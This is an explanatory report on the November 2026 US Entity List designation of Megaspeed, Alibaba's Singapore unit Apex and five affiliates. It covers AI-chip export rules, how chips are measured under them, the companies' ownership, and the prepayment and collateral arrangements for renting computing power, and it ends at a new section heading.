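# The US Entity List designation of Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026

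## Background: US export controls on AI chips and the Entity List

On 23 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce moved to add seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which US export rules let suppliers send goods only with a license. The best known is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). The others are Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata in Singapore, MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, and Megaspeed (Thailand) (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven were involved, or would become involved, in diverting advanced chips and computers, which means sending them to a user, place or purpose that the export rules do not allow.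 It did not state that any of the seven had diverted a chip. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). The Chinese technology group Alibaba, which owns Apex, told reporters that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

### Why the United States restricts AI chips

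Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of these operations at once. Data center GPUs also have fast memory and fast links between chips, so engineers can run many thousands of them as a single machine. Companies use the same kind of chip to run finished models for customers, so a developer who cannot get enough of them falls behind in both training and running models.

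The United States has restricted the sale of AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began the restrictions with a rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that cited China's military modernization, weapons design and surveillance. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave similar reasons and added cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as part of a wider effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier AI models, including civilian ones.

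### Which goods and movements the rules cover

The bureau administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Anyone shipping an item must first determine whether it is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the United States claims jurisdiction over its export, wherever in the world the item is. This category includes everything in the United States and everything of US origin, even after several resales abroad. It also includes foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts, and some goods made wholly abroad with US technology or equipment. The foreign direct product rules, which cover this last group, matter for AI chips because Nvidia, the leading designer, has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

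The regulations cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within a single foreign country, as when one Malaysian company hands a rack of servers to another. A license requirement can therefore apply each time a GPU changes hands, and a company with no American staff or offices can break US law by transferring one without a required license.

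Renting out a GPU's computing time does not move the chip, and for years US export controls did not cover it. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on the same type of chip in Singapore. BIS restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, four days before the department acted against Megaspeed.

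### How the rules measure a chip

Most goods subject to the EAR can be exported to most buyers without a license. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

BIS lists controlled items in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The first digit marks the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers). Some products, such as encryption equipment, have their main classification elsewhere on the list but contain chips that meet the 3A090 criteria. BIS adds the suffix ".z" to these products' classification numbers so that sellers cannot avoid the chip controls by citing the other classification.

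Two numbers decide whether a chip belongs in 3A090. One is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each such operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second. In practice, the calculation is that speed times the number of bits.

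The TPP formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A typical AI chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. In an example from BIS, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits, has a TPP of 4,800 either way. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Exporters must use the chip's speed for "dense" calculations and ignore the higher figures that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" ones, in which the chip skips zeros.

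Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. Its most powerful version has a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip of any size falls under the strictest paragraph of 3A090. Nvidia's specifications for that version list about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, which means about 989 trillion without it, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives the TPP.

The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimeters, counting only circuitry made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100's area is about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is a little over 19. The February 2025 text of 3A090 combines the two measures as follows.

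| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

The density test keeps designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones and selling them together. For example, three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each have a combined TPP of 4,800. If each chip's circuitry covers no more than about 270 square millimeters, a third of the H100's area, its density is at least 5.92, so it falls under 3A090.a on its own.

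Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, are outside both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800. Another paragraph, 3A090.c, covers the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

These criteria replaced a 2022 set that also included interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Manufacturers could avoid the earlier controls by slowing the links while keeping the full computing speed. The October 2023 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), introduced the present paragraphs .a and .b and, according to a summary in the National Law Review, dropped the interconnect test. BIS still used this definition of TPP in January 2026. Its rule of 19 November 2026 amended many parts of the EAR, including the one that contains 3A090, so the figures in the table need checking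 against the amended text.

### Destination, end use and end user

The EAR sort countries into groups to control exports by destination. China belongs to group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Sending advanced AI chips there requires a license, as does sending them to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a D:5 country or Macau. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore faces much the same license requirement as its parent, at least on paper.

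The controls were looser for independent companies in Southeast Asia. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, but the government never enforced it. In practice, a company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand with no Chinese parent could buy data-center GPUs without a license until the rule of 19 November 2026 imposed a license requirement on those three countries, as well as Indonesia and Brazil.

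End-use controls depend on what the recipient plans to do with a good. For example, a good that could otherwise be exported without a license may need one if the exporter knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer. These controls are weakened by the fact that the exporter often has little to go on except the buyer's word. BIS can send officials to check whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said, but it carries out these end-use checks for only a fraction of shipments.

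End-user controls apply to a named company or person, and the Entity List is the best known of them. It is in part 744 of the regulations, which also contains the end-use controls (eCFR, *Part 744—Control Policy*). The list lets BIS act when officials distrust a buyer but the item, the country and the declared use would not stop the sale.

### What it takes to put a company on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a rule that added 32 entities in September 2025, includes the legal test for listing a company. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The department's stated reason for listing Megaspeed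 and the other six companies follows the wording on risk almost exactly, so it could list them without finding that anyone had broken a rule.

BIS has listed companies on this basis before. In the same September 2025 rule, it wrote that an Indian company, AR Sales, had diverted or tried to divert US goods to Russia and had obstructed end-use checks. Its explanation for listing four Chinese companies under the NetForward name was a single sentence, which said they posed a risk of circumventing the controls and of diverting goods to other listed parties but gave no supporting facts. All five companies received the same treatment. An outsider cannot tell from an entry like NetForward's whether officials had strong evidence that they preferred to keep secret or rather thin evidence that met a low standard.

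The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can block a removal. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of BIS's powers, the bureau does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments before it lists a company, so a company may first learn of its listing when the listing is made public.

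Once a company is on the list, suppliers must apply for a license to send it any item covered by its entry, and most license exceptions are unavailable. This requirement applies whenever the listed company is a party to the transaction, even if another company is the buyer on the invoice. Many entries, including the seven of November 2026, cover "all items subject to the EAR". This includes ordinary goods that are not on the Commerce Control List, so a supplier may need a license for an office laptop as well as for an H100.

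In law, Megaspeed's listing creates a license requirement, and BIS could still grant a license. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) described the listing as barring Megaspeed from US-made semiconductors, which is a fair account of the likely effect. The chance of approval depends on the review policy in the entry. The seven companies face a presumption of denial, which means BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a reason not to. Case-by-case review is milder, because officials start with no fixed expectation. A "policy of denial" is harsher, and BIS applied it in September 2025 to three Turkish companies that it accused of supplying Russia.

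The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, provided that the exporter met conditions on supply, security and testing. BIS estimated 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when they don't expect a refusal. The milder policy covered only shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies anywhere else, so from January 2026 a Chinese group had a better chance of getting a license for an H200 at home than at a subsidiary in Singapore.

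## Megaspeed and its affiliated companies

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, a Singapore offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. The Tom's Hardware article *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions ties to the Chinese state but does not explain them.

The company changed hands twice in 2023. In March it was renamed Megaspeed International, and Huang Le Limited became its owner (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, the businesswoman who ran Megaspeed for the next eight months. Her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later drew wide attention to the company. In November a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's only shareholder.

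The transfer took place in the same month that the United States began requiring a license for advanced AI chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The requirement took effect on 17 November 2023. The timing does not show that the rule prompted the transfer, but Swiftdata's ownership matters because the rule would have applied to Megaspeed if a Chinese company ultimately owned Swiftdata.

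Megaspeed then grew very quickly. Its total assets rose from US$32.9 million in 2023 to almost US$3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from almost nothing to US$294.3 million, according to Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026). Its liabilities rose from US$22.9 million to almost US$3 billion, so the owners' own money paid for very little of the growth. In 2023, Megaspeed's assets exceeded its liabilities by only about US$10 million. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company lost US$20 million after tax in 2024, so its liabilities exceeded its assets by the end of that year unless the owners put in more capital.

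Auditors gave Megaspeed's accounts unqualified opinions, the most favorable kind. Such audits test whether the accounts give a fair picture of a company's finances, not whether the company complies with US export rules. Megaspeed has not published accounts for 2025.

### What Megaspeed sells and to whom

Megaspeed calls itself a specialized cloud provider and an Nvidia Cloud Partner. It buys servers, places them in data centers that other companies operate, and rents out the computing power. It advertises two Nvidia systems in particular: the HGX H100, which usually combines eight H100 chips on one board, and the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips of the newer Blackwell generation. Customers can also rent storage and virtual servers, and Megaspeed markets its services for film effects as well as for AI. By late 2025, it had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according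 to Bloomberg reporting that Liang cites.

Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes several leases for data center space in Malaysia. The largest was a US$897 million agreement with YTL DC South in May 2025, which covered 96 megawatts of capacity for seven years and required a US$300 million bank guarantee. That capacity would power several hundred GB200 NVL72 racks, which draw roughly 120 kilowatts each. In August 2025 Megaspeed recorded a proposed US$781 million deal with Computility Technology for a further 100 megawatts. Agreements with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science were worth US$122 million, US$66 million and US$53 million.

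Much less is known about the customers. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex is the one that appears repeatedly in the records. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), the records do not identify the final users of the computing power, show whether Chinese companies used it remotely, or show hardware reaching China. Reuters also could not establish which of the recorded transactions went ahead. An internal approval shows that Megaspeed planned a deal, but the equipment may never have arrived.

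### The five listed affiliates

BIS listed five companies besides Megaspeed and Apex. Swiftdata is Megaspeed's parent, and Liang describes the other four as its subsidiaries. BIS did not specify any ownership links in the rule or say which company took part in which transaction. The addresses below come from the rule, as tabulated in 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

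| Company | Owner | Addresses in the rule | Known role | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiftdata | Unclear | Three in Singapore, on Sin Ming Lane and Venture Drive | Holds all of Megaspeed's shares | Who controls it, and whether it has a business of its own |
| MSFusion | Megaspeed | Four in Malaysia: Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur, Iskandar Puteri and Kota Tinggi | Malaysian subsidiary | What it buys, sells or operates |
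| Speedmatrix | Megaspeed | Three in Malaysia: Eko Galleria in Johor, Klang in Selangor, and Johor Bahru | Orders servers for the group | Which orders arrived, and who used the equipment |
| PT Megaspeed International | Megaspeed | The same three as Speedmatrix | Probably the group's Indonesian company | Why BIS listed it under Malaysia |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Megaspeed | One in Bangkok's Pathum Wan district | Agreed to buy parts for a Bangkok data center | Whether the project went ahead, and for whom |

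Speedmatrix is the best documented of these companies. It placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. One entry from July 2025, for 249 computing modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips, was worth US$804 million. Speedmatrix also pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex in June 2024 as security for its contractual obligations, as Cheong and Liang found in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

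The group's companies also traded with one another. The Straits Times lists about US$300 million in cloud-service agreements between the Singapore and Malaysian companies and a US$44 million internal agreement for 200 servers with H200 chips. Computing power could therefore pass through more than one Megaspeed company before it reached a customer, which makes it harder for a supplier or an inspector to match a shipment to its user.

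The Thai company agreed to spend US$22 million on components for 85 racks of GB200 servers. None of the components were Nvidia products. Megaspeed planned to install the racks at a data center in Bangkok in April 2025.

Megaspeed reported seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets in its accounts for 2024, according to Cheong and Liang. BIS listed only four subsidiaries, so at least three of those seven are not on the Entity List.

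### Shared addresses and an old name

Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International share all three of their addresses. One is unit B0342 in block B of Eko Galleria, a commercial complex in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. MSFusion has an address next door, at B0341. The overlap suggests that the same people ran all three companies, or at least handled their paperwork. The addresses are little help in locating the chips, because a group like this keeps its servers in leased data centers.

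BIS lists "7Road International" and "7Road International Pte. Ltd." as aliases of both the Singapore company and the Thai one. The Singapore company had that name before March 2023. The Thai company's alias is hard to explain, since "Pte. Ltd." marks a private company registered in Singapore. The Thai company may have used its parent's old name in contracts or shipping documents, or officials may have copied the alias from one entry to the other.

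It is similarly unclear why BIS placed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, with no Indonesian address. "PT" stands for *perseroan terbatas*, the Indonesian term for a limited company, whereas private companies in Malaysia have "Sdn Bhd" in their names. Malaysia's trade ministry said that only two of the seven listed companies, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, came under Malaysia, according to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026).

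Megaspeed gives an office address in South Jakarta for a company it calls PT Megaspeed International Indonesia, and the records Reuters reviewed include loans involving an Indonesian subsidiary. Most likely, PT Megaspeed is an Indonesian company that has used Speedmatrix's offices in Malaysia, and BIS sorted its entries by address instead of by place of registration. But BIS may have made a mistake. Either way, a supplier with an order from Jakarta would find the company's name on the list but not its Jakarta address, and would have to work out whether it was the same company.

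### Alice Huang's positions

Company records and government statements differ on how long Alice Huang ran Megaspeed. Liang reports that she was its director and managing director from March to November 2023. Her formal role ended the month Swiftdata took over, before almost all of Megaspeed's growth.

The US and Singaporean governments both describe her as running the company long after that. Officials from both countries carried out a check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed her, according to The Business Times's *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The US account of that visit, as summarized in AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), describes her as Megaspeed's "then-CEO". Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in a statement of 12 November 2026, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang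 (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), that police investigated her because she was "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers" of the company.

The ministry's statement also suggests why the accounts differ. Singapore police concluded that Alice Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning. Police were investigating Megaspeed for possible false declarations, but found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any related offense.

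Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 and has no current role, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left company in August 2025* (2026). Singapore police still held her passport on that date, about two months after the officials' visit. The company's statement does not mention which post she gave up. Megaspeed did not answer Liang's question about the post and has said that it does not comment on her personal and private matters.

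A departure in August 2025 fits both governments' accounts but not the claim that her involvement ended in 2023. The evidence indicates that she gave up her registered posts in November 2023 but kept running the company for much of the next two years. The internal contracts that Reuters reviewed date from 2024 and 2025, so many of them were probably made while she was still running the company. This does not show that she approved any particular deal.

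### Tan Yong Pong and the registered offices

Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean also known as James Tan, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later, according to business filings described by AsiaOne, where his name appears as Tan Yong Peng. By November 2026 he was the only director of both companies. He signed Megaspeed's statement of 12 November 2026 as chairman and chief executive. Singapore's government says Alice Huang held both titles at the time of its investigation, and it is unclear when Tan took them over.

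Cheong writes in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026) that Straits Times reporters tried and failed to contact Tan before the statement appeared. Nearly two weeks later, Liang described Tan's whereabouts as unclear.

Megaspeed's registered office is in the Ocean Financial Centre, a tower on Collyer Quay in Singapore's business district. A reporter who visited in October 2025 saw no sign of activity, and journalists who tried in November 2026 could not get in. Swiftdata moved its registered address in April 2026 from an office building in Jurong East to Midview City, a business complex on Sin Ming Lane. When Liang visited on 11 November 2026, neighboring tenants said that an interior design firm occupied the unit. The firm's co-founder said that it had been there for more than four years and that he had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. He supposed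 that someone had used the address without his knowledge.

The address may have an ordinary explanation. Liang found that Swiftdata, Megaspeed and the interior design firm have the same company secretary, and secretaries who handle filings for many small companies sometimes register several of them at one address. A holding company that only owns shares may also not need an office. Even so, Swiftdata owns a business with almost US$3 billion in assets, and reporters could not use its registered address to find anyone who could speak for it.

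### Who controls Swiftdata

Tan's position as sole director does not establish who owns the group, because a director need not hold any shares. AsiaOne's account of the filings lists Swiftdata's officers but not its shareholders. Even the shareholders' names might not reveal the owner, since one person can hold shares on behalf of another. Singapore requires companies to keep a register of who ultimately controls them, but only public agencies can access it.

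Singapore's investigators may therefore know more than reporters do. The ministry's phrase "one of the key controllers" implies that Alice Huang shared control of Megaspeed with at least one other person. The ministry did not name anyone else or say whether her control came from owning shares, from her position or from an informal arrangement. The public evidence does not show whether she kept a stake through Swiftdata. If she did, the change of ownership in November 2023 was partly nominal. If she did not, someone else gained from Megaspeed's growth while she ran it.

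### Megaspeed's internal review

Megaspeed responded to the growing scrutiny in the statement that Tan signed, saying it had hired a US law firm to count all its GPUs and independently verify its compliance with export controls. It also said it had cooperated with BIS inspections and was ready to work with other US authorities. On 15 November it said outside lawyers would carry out a thorough internal investigation. It called its business "legitimate and lawful" and said recent reports about its operations lacked verifiable evidence.

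The lawyers could address part of the case against the company by checking every chip's serial number against sales records from Nvidia and the server makers, which could show whether any chips were missing. Megaspeed is paying for the review, however, so the review's value would depend on whether BIS or another outside body could inspect the results. To establish who had been using the chips, the lawyers would also need Megaspeed's customer contracts and the logs of who connected to its servers.

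## Apex, Alibaba and the renting of computing power

Five of the six companies listed alongside Megaspeed are its parent and subsidiaries. The sixth, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), belongs to Alibaba and was Megaspeed's customer. News reports often call all six related firms, as Liang does in one report before listing Apex separately from the other five. Reporters have found contracts, payments and collateral that link Megaspeed's group to Alibaba's, but no common owner.

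### Who owns Apex

Alibaba set up Apex in July 2023. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Apex's immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding. Apex's registered address is Lazada One, a building on Bras Basah Road that Alibaba leases with Lazada, its Southeast Asian shopping business.

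Under the chip rules, the license requirement depends on where the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Alibaba Group Holding is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, China, so from 17 November 2023 a supplier needed a license to send Apex an advanced AI chip, even to an address in Singapore.

Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed two months later, in January 2024, according to Singapore corporate records that Bloomberg found and Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*. The timing suggests that Alibaba began renting chips because it could no longer buy them freely. However, the two sides had been in contact since 2022, when Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang, according to reporting by The Information that Stanciuc recounts.

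### How the prepayments worked

The January 2024 agreement does not state its purpose, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that Alibaba was to rent AI computing capacity from Megaspeed. Apex paid up to about US$474 million in advance on 18 June 2024.

The same person called the payment a deposit and said such deposits were standard for "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. A neocloud often waits for a guaranteed customer before buying chips. Megaspeed had little choice but to wait, since its assets had exceeded its liabilities by only about US$10 million at the end of 2023. Apex's deposit was up to 47 times that amount. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment, according to customs records cited by Bloomberg.

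The New York Times described the same arrangement using other sources. Two people told the newspaper that Alibaba would commit to being a customer, and that Megaspeed used this commitment to raise money, buy Nvidia chips and place them in data centers that other companies ran. Alibaba and its customers could then use the chips remotely. Five people said that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor built by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. If Alibaba let its customers use these chips, the companies running programs on them may have had no contract with Megaspeed.

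In May 2026, Culper Research, an American short-seller, had alleged that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia purchases. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, as Cheong and Liang point out, so its claims needed independent support. Later reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and The New York Times support its account of where the money came from. They do not show that the financing was improper. A person familiar with the payments told Reuters that data center companies and their customers commonly make such arrangements.

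### What Apex received as security

Apex risked losing its US$474 million advance payment if Speedmatrix failed, so it took security over assets of Speedmatrix. This gave Apex the right to claim those assets if Speedmatrix did not meet its obligations. The security agreement is dated 18 June 2024, the same day as the payment, and Malaysian records showed it was still active on 11 November 2026.

Reports differ on what Speedmatrix pledged. Cheong and Liang, working from corporate records, list specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. Bloomberg reported that the collateral was shares in Speedmatrix. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). All three could be right, because lenders often take security over both a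 company's shares and its assets. Speedmatrix had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (about US$2 billion) at the end of 2024. The filings do not show how much of Apex's money the security covers.

### Why the published sums overlap

Reuters put Apex's total prepayments at about US$4.2 billion, citing one unnamed person. That figure covers payments to Megaspeed "and other companies", with no breakdown. It probably includes the US$474 million, which is better supported because it comes from corporate filings.

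The internal Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed list larger sums. The Straits Times describes two entries from March 2025 as refundable deposits. The first was US$2.12 billion for 615 computing modules, and the second was US$1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement that ran to March 2028. AsiaOne, carrying another Reuters report from the same day, calls the second an order. Smaller entries list US$110 million in further deposits, a US$50 million refund, and monthly service agreements of about US$14 million to US$16 million each in late 2024.

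The two large entries each come to about US$3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's July 2025 order for 249 GB300 modules cost about US$3.2 million per module, or US$3.8 million with the related components. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposits were close to the full price of the hardware.

Some of Apex's agreements also match Speedmatrix's purchases in quantity. One US$445 million agreement with Apex involves 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 servers with H200 chips for US$547 million. Another agreement, listed at US$1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, with delivery due by 28 February 2026. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 rack of 72 chips runs at 180 petaflops for dense 16-bit calculations, so 249 racks would supply exactly 44,820. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300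 modules. The records do not link these entries, but the matches strongly suggest that Speedmatrix bought particular machines to fill Apex's orders.

Bloomberg estimated from trade records that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Adding Apex's US$4.2 billion in prepayments to that figure would count much of the same money twice, first when Apex paid it and again when Megaspeed spent it. The US$13.3 billion total that Reuters gives for the internal records has a similar problem, because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions.

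### Who owned, held and controlled the chips

Export rules depend on who receives a chip and who uses it, and in a rental these may be different companies. The contracts between Apex and Megaspeed are not public. The table shows how such a rental normally works, assuming that Speedmatrix bought the servers and had no Chinese parent.

| Stage | Title | Possession | Control | Export rules before 19 November 2026 |
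|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex pays a deposit | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | No chip moves, so there is no export |
| Speedmatrix buys servers | Speedmatrix | Speedmatrix, in a leased data center | Speedmatrix | An export or reexport, usually without a license |
| Speedmatrix pledges the servers | Speedmatrix, subject to Apex's claim | Speedmatrix | Speedmatrix, unless it defaults | No transfer unless Apex enforces its claim |
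| Apex rents the servers | Speedmatrix | Speedmatrix | Apex chooses what to run; Speedmatrix can cut off access | Not an export, under BIS's 2009 opinion |

Under this arrangement, Apex could use advanced chips for years without any supplier needing a license to send them to a Chinese-owned company. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the exported item, and Apex did not receive the chips, though it may have used them.

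This conclusion depends on Speedmatrix having bought the servers for itself. AsiaOne notes that the United States introduced rules in 2023 to curb shipments of restricted chips that other companies had acquired for Chinese ones. US officials could argue that Speedmatrix was a buyer in name only, because Apex seems to have paid most of the cost in advance, set the quantities and held a claim on the equipment. Megaspeed could answer that Speedmatrix owned the servers, placed them in space it had leased and charged for their use. The deposits were also refundable, so Apex was due to get back its money at the end, not the machines. The available evidence fits a real rental with an unusually large deposit, but the full contracts could change that. A clause letting Apex keep the servers or decide where they went, for example, would make the deal look much more like a purchase.

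Apex's security could also have led to a transfer. If Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken the servers, they would have passed to a company with a Chinese parent, and such transfers required a license from November 2023 onward. Apex could have avoided this by having the servers sold to another buyer and taking the proceeds. If Apex had instead taken over Speedmatrix's shares, the servers would have stayed in place, but Speedmatrix would then have had a Chinese parent and needed a license for any advanced chips it bought later.

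### Alibaba's reply

Alibaba rejected the listing the day after BIS announced it. A spokesperson called it "erroneous" because "Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and said the company would "seek all legal avenues" to protect its rights and reputation. Caixin's *美国将Megaspeed等东南亚公司加入出口管制黑名单 其中一家与阿里关联* (2026) includes the same denial. A week later, Reuters asked Alibaba about Megaspeed's internal records and received no response. China's government has denied an earlier allegation that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain controlled chips.

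In its statement, Alibaba does not dispute that Apex rented computing power or paid for it in advance. The statement also does not fully answer the government's case, because a significant risk of future diversion is enough for a listing.

Apex can ask the End-User Review Committee to remove it from the list, but removal takes a unanimous vote. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Apex would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

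### Why BIS might list a tenant

BIS gave the same reason for all seven companies and did not explain Apex's listing separately. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear which findings had led to the listing, which may be the first of an Alibaba unit.

BIS probably listed Apex partly because Apex also rented computing power from other providers. If BIS had listed only the Megaspeed companies, Apex could have moved to another provider in the region, and Reuters' source said it had already paid several in advance. Now that Apex is listed, any supplier to those providers has reason to ask whether Apex is a party to the sale. The listing also covers all items subject to the EAR, so Apex would now need a license to take over Speedmatrix's ordinary network equipment as well as its AI chips.

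Officials may also have worried about who would use the chips. In June 2026 the United States added Alibaba to a list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). This list is separate from the Entity List. The New York Times later reported that Alibaba had co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou with strong ties to China's military, where researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. Alibaba called the report groundless and denied doing military work. The newspaper could not establish whether the lab had used any of Megaspeed's chips.

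BIS may instead have evidence that chips physically went missing. Two people told The New York Times that chips meant for data centers like the one in Johor were sometimes smuggled into China. Stanciuc's summary of their account does not connect Apex to the smuggling, and BIS has not published any evidence that does.

The case against listing Apex is that a tenant who never holds a chip cannot ship it anywhere, and BIS had long treated remote rental as outside its rules. BIS's stated reason refers to the diversion of "advanced computing commodities", which most naturally means hardware. If BIS was concerned only that Alibaba rented chips in Malaysia, the new rule on remote access addressed that more directly. The case for listing Apex is stronger if officials feared that Apex would gain control of the servers or was the real buyer.

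## How chips or computing could reach Chinese users, and the evidence about Megaspeed

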